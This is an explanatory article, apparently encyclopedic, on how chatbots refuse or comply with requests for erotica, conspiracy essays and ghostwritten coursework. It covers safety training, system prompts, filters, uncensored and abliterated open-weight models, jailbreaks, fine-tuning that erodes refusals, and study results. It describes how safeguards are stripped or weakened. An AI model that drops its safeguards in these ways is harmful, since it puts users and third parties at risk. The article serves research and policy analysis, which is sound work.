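# Sexual content, conspiracy material and academic cheating in unrestricted AI chatbots

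## The three kinds of request and the places where a chatbot can refuse them

An AI chatbot answers requests with text generated by a large language model. The model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company adjusts using vast amounts of writing until the model can plausibly continue almost any text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are among the most widely used chatbots, and all three refuse some requests. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines, wholly or in substance, to do what the user asked. Many other chatbots refuse less, including "uncensored" models that someone has altered to refuse less.

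Sexual content, conspiracy material and academic cheating are a good test of how much such differences matter, because much of what people ask for is legal for an adult to write or read, and reasonable people disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse it. Few people would dispute that a chatbot should refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent.

### What people ask for

Each of the three labels covers requests that have little in common. Sexual content, for example, includes both a teenager's question about contraception and a demand for a fake nude of a classmate. It helps to split the requests under each label by what the user wants: information about the subject, a piece of fiction or persuasion, or direct help with an act.

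| | Information | Fictional or persuasive text | Direct help with an act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | How does conception happen? | An explicit story about two adults | Making a sexual image of a real person without consent |
| Conspiracy material | Why do some people think the Moon landings were staged? | An essay arguing that the Earth is flat | Posts for a network of fake accounts that accuse a named person of a plot |
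| Academic cheating | What counts as plagiarism? | An essay on a set question | Answers to an exam while the student is sitting it |

Most of the dispute is about the middle column. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to refuse the questions in the left column, and the acts in the right column have victims or openly break somebody's rules. Cheating fits the grid least well, because one student can use an essay as a model answer while another hands in the same essay as their own work.

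Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, sexual content involving minors is the only material that a model must never produce, even in fiction. Non-graphic sex education and accounts of abuse are still allowed. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots against a list of harms but left out sexual content involving minors because of its legal status.

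### Four questions that people run together

A request raises four separate questions: whether it is illegal, whether the company's usage policy forbids it, whether the model refuses it, and whether it does any harm. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all four.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes an example close to the explicit story request. A user wants a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the correct reply declines the explicit part and offers a non-graphic version. That restriction still held in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. Yet OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the separate rules for what customers may do, do not ban erotica between consenting adults. They ban sexual violence, intimate content without consent, the sexualising of anyone under 18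 and the exposure of minors to sexual material. ChatGPT therefore refuses to write the explicit train story even though an adult who asks for it breaks no law in most countries and none of those usage rules. Claude's refusal matches Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which bans all sexually explicit content, including "erotic chats".

OpenAI bans "academic dishonesty", and Anthropic bans submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. But a model asked for 1,500 words on the causes of the First World War cannot tell whether the student will hand them in. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can rarely determine a user's intent or what will happen to the text afterwards. OpenAI's rules tell the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to quiz users about their motives in order to decide whether to refuse. Some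 policy breaches depend on how people use the text, and OpenAI deals with those outside the model. Its examples are spam and scams, but the description fits cheating equally well. The model therefore writes the essay, and any breach or harm depends on whether the student learns from it or submits it as their own work.

An OpenAI model asked whether the Earth is flat should answer from the evidence by default, but a user can override that default. The model should generally write a one-sided case on request, and the company's own examples include an argument that Stalin was a good leader. A flat-Earth essay would seem to be allowed on the same grounds, and OpenAI's usage policies do not mention conspiracy theories. Anthropic forbids "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual, or entity", which would cover a flat-Earth essay if it accused NASA of lying, as such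 essays tend to. Anthropic's ban on false or misleading scientific information might cover the essay anyway. It is hard to find much harm in a flat-Earth essay, but a similar essay about a religious minority could easily be harmful.

Legislators have chosen different categories again. Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026 to put safety duties on social media and chatbots, covers seven categories of harm: child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, the bullying of children, inducing children to harm themselves, fomenting hatred, inciting violence, and violent extremism or terrorism. It does not cover erotica between adults, flat-earth beliefs or ghostwritten essays. The bill's categories overlap with the three kinds of request only in fake nudes and in conspiracy theories that stir up hatred.

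Anthropic does not treat a refusal as proof of wrongdoing, and tells its customers that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its first round of training, a model continues whatever text it receives and does not systematically refuse requests. It learns to refuse in a later stage, safety training, which usually has two steps.

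The first uses example answers. People, or another model working from written rules, write conversations in which a user asks for something and the chatbot replies as the company would like. For the train story, that reply is the toned-down version; for a question about what happens during intercourse, it is a plain biological answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make such replies more likely. The mix of examples matters because a model trained on examples where the word "sex" appeared only next to refusals would learn to refuse the biology question too.

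In the second step the model earns rewards for preferred answers. It produces two replies to the same request, and a person or a second model picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices a separate program, the reward model, learns to give any reply a score. The usual method fits the scores so that the probability of a judge preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

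Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 88%. Further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, generally with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one variant, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges replies against a written list of principles, and in another, OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about the rules before it answers. Companies also train models to give a softened answer where they would once have refused flatly, which complicates any count of refusals because someone has to decide whether an answer like the non-graphic train story counts as one.

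This training gives the model a tendency to refuse some requests, not a list of banned topics to check. OpenAI names several ordinary reasons why a model's behaviour can differ from the written rules: training lags behind changes to the rules, no training set covers every unusual case, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. Steel and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, call the training "shallow" because it mainly shapes the opening words of a reply and its effect weakens under pressure over a long conversation.

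The written rules also leave gaps. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests, each designed to set two reasonable values against each other, and put them to twelve models from four companies. In over 220,000 cases, at least two models differed markedly in which value they favoured. They then took 1,000 requests at random and had three of the twelve models judge the replies of the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own rules. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models being judged. In about 24% of cases, at least one reply failed or was judged "ambiguous". The requests were deliberately difficult, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. The judges agreed only about 70% of the time, which suggests that the wording of the rules is part of the problem.

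### Five places to stop a request

Safety training is the only safeguard that sits inside the model. A company can add four more around it.

One place a chatbot can refuse is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI ranks instructions by source. Its own fixed rules come first, then rules that only OpenAI can change, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Only OpenAI can lift the restriction on erotica, but a developer may instruct a chatbot to argue one side of a controversy, because the default of giving a balanced view ranks at the user's level. A system prompt can also add restrictions. For example, a school could tell its tutoring bot never to write a finished essay.

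Automated filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that screen the user's message and the chatbot's reply. They can block a request before the chatbot's model sees it, or cut an answer off halfway through. They can recognise explicit sex fairly easily, but cheating is harder to detect because an essay on *Hamlet* can read the same whether or not a student plans to hand it in.

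Account and age checks change the rules according to who is asking. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it identifies as under 18 into a separate version of its chatbot. That version may not use romantic language. It also has tighter limits on explicit sexual content, and its study features guide students towards a solution instead of supplying the essay, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). This safeguard covers homework, but only for teenagers whom OpenAI has identified, and the study mode comes on by default only during hours that the teenager or a parent has chosen. In October, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, had tested the teen version and found that its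 safeguards did not work as promised.

The last stage is enforcement after the fact. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated detection backed by human reviewers, penalties ranging from a warning to loss of the account, and an appeals process. Anthropic may also slow down or limit a customer's access. These measures can only affect later requests, because they can't take back a reply that the user has already copied.

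### One request in three settings

When an adult asks for the explicit train story in ChatGPT's ordinary consumer app, all five safeguards are available. The account gives OpenAI some information about the user's age, though a wrong guess could put an adult under the rules for teenagers. A filter may screen the message. The model then receives it along with OpenAI's system prompt and, if the safety training works, offers the tamer version. If the model still writes an explicit passage, a second filter may stop it. The exchange stays attached to an account that the company can review and close. Steel and colleagues stress that all these controls are optional, so the user gets only the ones the company has switched on.

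Suppose the same person uses a story-writing app from a small firm that rents the model through an API, the interface that connects developers' software to a company's model. The model keeps its safety training, but the small firm controls most of the rest, including the instructions to the model and whether to check users' ages. Filters vary by supplier. Steel and colleagues found that Google's API still ran a child-safety filter where the others did not, while OpenAI offered its moderation tool as a separate service that developers had to add. The account belongs to the firm, so any penalty from the supplier falls on the firm, and the model cannot detect whether a separate person is using the app. By default, the API also keeps no memory between requests. The same model can therefore behave quite differently in the supplier's own app and through the API.

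In the third setting, the user downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain, run and alter, and uses it on a home computer. There is no account or age check, and the user writes the system prompt or leaves it blank. Filters can run on the same machine, but the user does not have to install them. Some publishers attach licence terms that forbid certain uses, but they cannot see what happens on a private computer. The only remaining safeguard is the model's safety training. It may well still make the model refuse the train story, but the user can remove it by altering the weights.

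## What counts as an unrestricted chatbot

People usually call a model altered in this way "uncensored". Some websites that run ordinary models also advertise them as uncensored, and researchers have applied the word to unaltered models.

### Where "uncensored" came from

The label spread in 2023 with a series of releases by the developer Eric Hartford. Developers at the time were building chatbots from base models such as Meta's LLaMA, which have been through only the first round of training. They often taught these models to hold a conversation using example answers written by ChatGPT. Hartford explained in *Uncensored Models* that the examples included ChatGPT's refusals, so chatbots such as Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM learned to refuse as well. He removed as many refusals and supposedly biased answers as possible from the examples and trained a new version of WizardLM on the rest, rather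 than altering the finished model.

Hartford made modest claims for these releases. The model card (the description published with a model) for cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored* says that no "truly uncensored" model exists, because LLaMA itself has "inherent ethical beliefs", and that this one will only comply more than the original WizardLM. The card for a larger version, QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, says that the aim was to let other people add alignment "of any sort" separately. The title of an early copy compressed for home computers, *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*, has "uncensored" in inverted commas.

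The word has since come to cover much more. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for 15 terms including "uncensored", "lewd" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used search terms including "abliterated" and "roleplay". Abliteration means editing a model's parameters to weaken its tendency to refuse, without retraining it. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered uncensored models made by other methods on Hugging Face, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. That headline is a stronger claim than Hartford's, and it overstates the evidence. Sokhansanj notes that a model advertised as uncensored may still refuse some requests.

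### Six things that share the name

| | What someone changed | Who can undo it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive product | The company's rules, and whatever enforces them | The company | Until the company changes its policy |
| Permissive persona | The system prompt | Whoever controls the system prompt | As long as the prompt stays in place |
| Jailbroken model | The user's message | The user, by starting afresh; the company, by blocking the trick | Usually one conversation |
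| Uncensored model | The parameters of an open-weight model | Anyone with a copy, but only for that copy | Permanently |
| Base model | Nothing | Anyone with a copy, by adding safety training | Until someone adds it |
| Model trained for explicit content | The parameters, through training on sexual text | Anyone with a copy, but only for that copy | Permanently |

A single service can combine several of these. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play website that Lin and colleagues examined, ran two of the community's uncensored models under new names. Subscribers on its more expensive plans could also choose OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o. The site was permissive, but it had begun to remove role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The researchers found 52 websites running models they class as uncensored, and 71% of these sites also offered censored or closed models. A customer of an "uncensored" chatbot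 may therefore be talking to a model that its developer trained to refuse some requests.

A persona can make a chatbot refuse fewer harmful requests without any change to the underlying model. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests to a small Llama 3 model, which refused 91% of them. When they added unsafe guidelines to the system prompt, it refused 63%. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so deleting the guidelines would restore the higher refusal rate.

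A jailbreak is also only text, but it comes from the user, usually against the wishes of whoever runs the service. Sokhansanj separates jailbreaks from uncensored models because a provider can patch a jailbreak. That is true of a chatbot running on the provider's own computers, but a developer cannot force a fix onto copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Removing most refusals from an open-weight model takes little money or expertise. How much of the model's safety training survives depends partly on the stage at which the developer added it. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that refusal training alone was the most fragile protection against abliteration, a method of removing refusals. Models resisted it somewhat better when their developers had also filtered and rewritten the text used in the first round of training.

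Uncensored models differ from models trained for explicit content, though people often confuse them because both have changed parameters and both may write erotica. Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training data. One consists of ordinary conversations with the refusals removed, as in Hartford's releases. The other contains the harmful or explicit material itself, which developers have generated with other models or copied from Reddit and role-play forums. This second kind teaches a model to write such material and may also weaken its refusals, but a model could in principle learn to write good sex scenes and still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Among the models whose makers named their datasets, 454 were trained on harmful or explicit material and 183 on data without refusals.

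### How refusals weaken by accident

Further training can unintentionally remove a model's refusals, because it changes the same parameters that safety training adjusted. For example, a firm that fine-tunes a chatbot to sound more like its staff may also change what the chatbot refuses, even if every training example is harmless.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, found that a little further training on ordinary material can make a chat model more toxic. They tested 28 small, now outdated models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on 2,400 prompts, many of them abusive. An automatic classifier counted toxic replies, meaning those that attacked people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or gender. The developers' chat training had reduced such replies, for example from 5.0% to 1.1% in Google's Gemma 2B. The researchers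 then trained six chat models a little further on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 ordinary questions and writing tasks, and toxic replies increased in five of them. In Gemma 2B they rose to 8.8%, higher than before Google's chat training, while Llama 2 showed no credible change.

Toxicity is only a rough stand-in for refusal, though, because a model that seldom refuses can also seldom be abusive. Hawkins and colleagues also tested an abliterated version of a newer Gemma model, edited specifically to stop it refusing. It gave toxic replies to 0.8% of the prompts, compared with 0.6% for the original.

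Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 to play different characters, then gave them a standard set of harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 98.5% to an average of 74.8%, and it fell further for more villainous characters. The copy playing Po, the *Kung Fu Panda* hero in the paper's title, gave harmful answers in his playful tone. Developers can avoid much of this drop in refusals. In a smaller trial with ten characters, Llama 3 refused 76% of the requests after normal fine-tuning, but 92.5% after fine-tuning with a method that kept it close to its old behaviour on the riskiest training examples. It played the characters about as well with either method.

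In the largest and newest of these experiments, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026) made 138 versions of eight chat models by fine-tuning them on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

The effect on refusals depended heavily on the kind of training data. The researchers used three collections of general instructions and answers, including one about programming, and two narrower sets of school mathematics problems and medical exam questions. With the training method that needed less computing power, 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection, weakened refusals in all 21 attempts across seven models, typically by 22 points. Dolly, another general collection, weakened them in 18 of 21. The mathematics and medical questions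 mostly left refusals unchanged, although the mathematics questions raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied by chance, with repeated runs on the same model and data differing by up to 26 points. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that refusals are intact because the data looked harmless or an earlier run went well.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the weakened models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, they built a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and sorts harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe still sorted almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the reply began, however, the separation between harmful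 and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the weakened models, compared with 87% in the others.

The models still encoded the information that a request was harmful, but it had weakened by the point where the model starts its answer. This fits an idea Steel and colleagues took from earlier research, that safety training mainly shapes a reply's opening words. However, detecting information with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses it. The experiments also relied on plainly harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank, so refusals of erotic stories or flat-Earth essays may not weaken in the same way.

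### Hard cases

The French company Mistral AI released Mistral-7B-v0.1 as a base model. Its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* says that the model "therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". Lin and colleagues count any model without proper filters and ethical safeguards as uncensored, so they include Mistral-7B-v0.1, which tops their list with almost 20 million downloads. It is better to keep the term for a model that someone has made to refuse much less than the original. That definition excludes Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had no trained refusals to remove.

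The choice of definition greatly affects the figures. Five of the ten most downloaded models on the list are base models, and two more are Mistral's own chat models. Together, these seven account for roughly 40% of all downloads in the study, based on its average per model. Using the total to measure demand for altered models would therefore greatly overestimate that demand.

Chat models are also hard to classify. In its model card, Mistral AI calls *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1* a "quick demonstration" and says that it, too, has no moderation mechanisms. The company trained it to follow instructions but did not add safeguards, so for this purpose it belongs with the base models, even though it works as a chatbot.

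A model without safety training can still refuse requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests in which base models refused 48% of harmful requests, against 90% for chat models. Some recent base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT conversations in their training text. But Pythia, an older base model, refused 13%, the post's author reported in a comment under it. When the text before the request described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every request, though often incompetently. Polite assistants in that kind of text often decline requests, and the model continued the pattern.

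Zhao and colleagues trained role-play models to imitate characters, and the models refused fewer harmful requests as a side effect. They still refused about three-quarters of them, so "weakened" describes the models better than "uncensored". But if someone published one on Hugging Face with "roleplay" in its name, Sokhansanj's search would include it. Comparing a model's refusals with those of the original is a more reliable test than searching by name or going by the maker's intention, which many model cards don't mention. However, nobody has agreed how large the drop in refusals must be. Cao and colleagues used ten points, which is a low threshold, since some models that met it still refused nearly nine in ten harmful requests.

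Some unaltered models often comply with harmful requests. Ministral-8B, another Mistral chat model, complied with 24% of the harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' test before any fine-tuning. No fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B complied with as many, including the versions with weakened refusals. The term "uncensored" describes how a model was changed, so an unaltered model can be more permissive than an uncensored one.

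Whether a model counts as unaltered depends on which release the comparison starts from. In Sokhansanj's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, as released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 39% of unsafe requests, while none of the other four unmodified models exceeded 18%. But DeepSeek had made it by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of a larger DeepSeek model, so it counts as modified if the comparison starts with Alibaba's release.

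## How much modified and unmodified models refuse

In the main experiment of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj gave the same requests to 20 modified open-weight models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, a gap too wide to be due to chance. But none of the requests involved sexual content or academic cheating, and the best evidence on sexual content comes from tests of unmodified models.

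### One list of requests for 25 models

Sokhansanj chose the modified models by grouping those found on Hugging Face according to their original model, then favouring the largest and most recent in each group. All 20 had at least 14 billion parameters, although the most common size in the collection was about eight billion. The unmodified models were two of Alibaba's Qwen models, one each from Meta and Mistral, and the DeepSeek model that complied with 39% of requests.

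DeepSeek's larger R1 model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. The list left out the standard safety benchmarks because developers may have trained uncensored models on them, which would make those models look more compliant than they are. Three requests were simple jailbreaks, and the rest asked directly for things such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people.

GPT-5 then sorted each reply into one of six classes: flat refusal, refusal with an explanation, refusal with a safer alternative, partial compliance, full compliance, and garbled or failed output. The compliance rate combines partial and full compliance.

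Sokhansanj chose GPT-5 as the judge after labelling 300 replies by hand and comparing five candidates with those labels. GPT-5 matched the hand labels on whether a model had complied 99.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The agreement is reassuring, but one person made all the labels, and someone else might distinguish vague answers from refusals differently.

People who cite the study sometimes give 74.1% for the modified models. That figure comes from the September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which covered the same 25 models and put the unmodified average at 18.8%. The later averages, 80.0% and 19.2%, are better. The preprint used a DeepSeek model as its judge, and when Sokhansanj later checked that judge against the 300 labels, it had misjudged one reply in nine. Neither version explains why the averages changed, but the new judge is the most likely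 cause. A judge that missed 7.4% of compliant replies and made no other mistakes would lower the modified average from 80.0% to 74.1%, but the unmodified average only from 19.2% to 17.8%, because the unmodified models gave far fewer compliant replies.

### How firm the figures are

The article describes 50 requests, but its appendix prints 49, and the published percentages fit 49. The DeepSeek model's 39%, for instance, is 19 out of 49, and no whole number out of 50 gives 39%. For one model with a compliance rate of 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is

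1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 49) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 points either way. Two models that score 78% and 84% may therefore be equally permissive. The formula also assumes that the requests are a random sample of similar ones. These were hand-picked, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The modified models' average of 80.0% is much more precise than the unmodified models' 19.2%, because it comes from 20 models rather than five. Individual models' rates had a standard deviation of about 12 points in both groups, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points for the modified average and about 15 for the unmodified one. Even if both averages were off by their full margins in the directions that narrow the gap, they would still be about 40 points apart.

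The DeepSeek model strongly affects the average for unmodified models. The other four complied with 28 of 196 requests, or about 14%.

The two averages also come from different sets of models, so part of the gap could reflect which models Sokhansanj picked. Comparing a model with an altered version of itself avoids that problem, and this is possible for three of the five unmodified models. The figures below are from the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, so they rely on the weaker judge.

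| Original model | Compliance of the original | Compliance of the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12% | 82%, or 96% for a version with extra fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41% | 59% |

Both Qwen models complied with far more requests after modification. The DeepSeek model refused less to begin with, and its 18-point rise in compliance is about as large as the margin of error on the difference. The lowest-ranked modified model in the preprint, an abliterated Llama derivative, complied with 35% of requests, fewer than the unmodified DeepSeek model. Model size made no consistent difference within the range tested.

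### What the requests were about

Of the 49 requests, 23 concerned Chinese regulations. Few people outside China would object to some of these, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence or a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Unmodified models complied more readily with requests in the "social harm" group, which contained many of these, and Sokhansanj suggests that the Chinese material may be why. The 19.2% figure therefore does not mean that ordinary models help with one dangerous request in five.

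Modification raised compliance with requests in the "harmful instructions" category from effectively zero to more than 75%. The category had three requests, about making drugs, phishing and persuading someone to self-harm. Compliance rose least for requests involving bias, perhaps because people who make uncensored models care less about removing those refusals.

Unmodified models complied with 30% of the misinformation requests linked to EU law. That is three of ten replies, because the category contained only two requests, each put to five models. One request was for a fake news article about the European Parliament, and the other was for anti-vaccination posts in the name of a health authority.

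The list includes requests for conspiracy material but none for sexual content or academic cheating. About four requests qualify: an argument denying the Holocaust, a theory about a Jewish plot for global control, a tweet claiming that vaccines are meant to depopulate the Global South and, more doubtfully, a post saying that COVID-19 leaked from a Wuhan laboratory. The first three are much nastier than a flat-Earth essay, so a model's response to them is a poor guide to whether it would write one.

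None of the requests in this experiment were for sexual content. The closest to schoolwork was for a script for an AI tutor that guilt-trips students into buying premium features. A model that writes phishing scripts would probably also write an explicit story about two adults, but the experiment did not test that. For coursework, the original model's behavior matters more, because if it already writes essays on request, there are no refusals to remove.

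### Refusals by subject in mainstream models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke down refusals by subject in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They put 200 harmful requests to 12 models, four of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning, making 16 sets of replies. Two-thirds of the requests came from SORRY-Bench, an older refusal benchmark, and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter model, sorted the requests into 14 categories.

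The models complied with 21% of requests, 17% fully and 4% partly. The rate ranged from 8% for the smallest Llama to 38% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on. The overall rate is close to Sokhansanj's 19.2%, but the requests and models were different, so the similarity means little.

| Category | Requests | Average refusal rate | Lowest and highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 12 | 95% | 85% to 100% |
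| Sex-related crimes | 16 | 92% | 81% to 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 15 | 91% | 71% to 100% |
| Hate | 24 | about 78% | 65% to 91% |
| Elections | 10 | about 73% | 50% to 100% |
| Sexual content | 25 | about 71% | 40% to 88% |
| Defamation | 13 | about 70% | 17% to 100% |
| Specialised advice | 10 | 47% | 20% to 80% |

Sexual content was among the subjects that models refused least, and they refused it much less often than sex-related crimes. They seem to have treated writing explicit material as less serious than helping someone commit a sexual offence. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88% of the requests for sexual content, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused half and Qwen3-32B with reasoning refused 40%. With 25 requests, each model's rate has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, so the difference between Claude and Qwen is real, but the difference between Gemini and Qwen may not be.

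An unmodified Qwen model therefore wrote explicit material more often than it refused, at least on these requests. Someone who wanted erotica could get much of it by choosing a different unmodified model instead of an uncensored one.

None of the 14 categories covers conspiracy theories or academic cheating. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the filter labelled unsafe, which excluded 87 of SORRY-Bench's 440 basic requests and may have removed many on both subjects. A filter built to catch dangerous content is unlikely to flag an essay on *Hamlet*, or even one arguing that the Moon landings were staged. Dropping mild requests also raises the overall refusal rate, because models are more likely to refuse the requests that remain.

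Li and colleagues mainly studied how models word their refusals. Models gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request might do, in 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, and cited their own rules in only 6%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. An adult who asks for a legal explicit story may well find a moral objection more irritating than a plain statement that the company doesn't allow it, but the researchers did not test how users react.

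### Talking about sex and writing about it

Models that refuse to write sexual material will usually discuss it. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) tested six models with 17 differently worded questions about each of 400 books. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries, most often over sexual content. The other half were similar in date and genre but had no record of complaints. Of the 40,800 replies, 30 (0.07%) were refusals.

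About 27 of those 30 refusals concerned the challenged books, and about three concerned the other group. The refusal rates differed by 0.12 percentage points, which is statistically significant but far too small for a user to notice.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. In Li and colleagues' test, it refused 76% of the requests classed as sexual content. In the books study, it was asked 6,800 questions and refused at most 0.4% of them, since there were only 30 refusals across all models. GPT-4o will explain why a school library removed a novel for its sex scenes but refuse to write a sex scene. This fits the split between information and fiction described in the first section, although questions about published novels are among the safest on any sensitive subject.

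The models used cautionary phrases such as "mature content" more often in replies about the challenged books, by 8 to 15 percentage points depending on the model. The gap grew to 19 points when Yu and colleagues asked for a neutral library note on why people had challenged a book. It reversed slightly when they asked about a book's most controversial or explicit scenes, because the models became cautious about every book.

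Software counted the refusals and warnings by searching for set phrases, so it could have missed an unusually worded refusal. Keyword matching is a bigger problem for the study's count of replies that mention sexual content, because a reply assuring a parent that a book has no explicit scenes could be included. Replies about the unchallenged books mentioned sexual content 38% to 51% of the time, although only about 5% of those books contain any.

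### Broad benchmarks

A single overall score on a large safety benchmark hides the differences between the three kinds of request. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists six models' scores, retrieved in November 2025, on five tests where 1 is the best possible result. The models' averages are close together, from 0.84 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5.

Nearly all the variation comes from one test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Grok-4 scored 0.40, DeepSeek R1 0.47 and GPT-5 0.98. No model scored below 0.92 on the other four tests. One of these, SimpleSafetyTests, also consists of harmful requests, but they are blunter, and Grok-4 scored 0.92. People could therefore describe Grok-4 as usually failing or rarely failing, depending on which of these two tests they quote.

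The average also mixes different abilities. One of the tests measures bias in answers to multiple-choice questions. Another, XSTest, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, to detect models that refuse too much. A model can do well on both and still write anything a user asks for. None of the five scores measures erotica, conspiracy essays or coursework separately.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

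Compliance rates do not measure the quality of the answers. Sokhansanj's "full compliance" means that the model gave a complete and unrestricted reply, which can still be wrong. In the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the modified models complied fully with about 64% of requests on average, so roughly ten percentage points of the 74.1% were partial answers, typically vague ones.

Researchers disagree about whether removing refusals makes a model less capable. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, warns that abliteration can measurably degrade performance and that its results are uncertain for the largest models. Sokhansanj argues that a model can be made more compliant without losing ability, citing earlier research and his own finding that only 0.6% of the modified models' replies were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. But that experiment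 included no ordinary tasks, and a model's writing can get noticeably worse long before it turns into nonsense. People who want stories or essays care mostly about quality, so a modest loss could matter more to them than a few extra percentage points of compliance.

Partial help is hard to score. Under Sokhansanj's scheme, a judge could class the non-graphic train story as either a refusal that offers a safer alternative or partial compliance, and only partial compliance would raise the compliance rate. Li and colleagues tell their judge to count a reply as partial compliance if it delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for, so the story would probably count as compliance. Even among the replies they classed as refusals, 39% contained substantial help with something safer.

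Companies might not count refusals. In its tests of GPT-5, OpenAI used other models to check whether each reply broke its content policy. A refusal and a useful answer that stays within the rules both pass. This is a sensible way to measure safety, but the score doesn't show how often the model refused.

The models used as judges also make errors. In Li and colleagues' study, the main judge, GPT-5.5, matched human readers' judgments on whether a model had complied in 95 of 100 replies. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, but Anthropic's filters blocked five of the 100 examples as too harmful to process. In the main study, GPT-5.5 failed to classify 17 replies. These numbers are small, but the missing cases are likely to be among the most extreme.

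Filters block some requests before the model replies, which leaves the judge no reply to assess. Google's filters blocked 19 of the 200 requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same number were blocked for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues left these out of their category figures, so users of those two services would meet more refusals than the table suggests. Filters blocked none of the requests to the Llama and Qwen models.

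Sokhansanj sent each request as a single message and recorded the first reply, so the results do not show how refusals can weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI expects its models to score lower on its second, harder set of tests, which is built from conversations with many turns.

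## Sexual content

Li and colleagues' average refusal rate of 71% for sexual content covers requests with very different consequences. An explicit story about two fictional adults has no obvious victim, but a sexual image of a classmate does, and a sexual image of a child is a crime in most countries. Law and company policy treat four kinds of material differently: fiction between adults, sexual role-play with a companion character, sexual material about real people, and anything sexual that involves minors.

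### What the law and the companies allow

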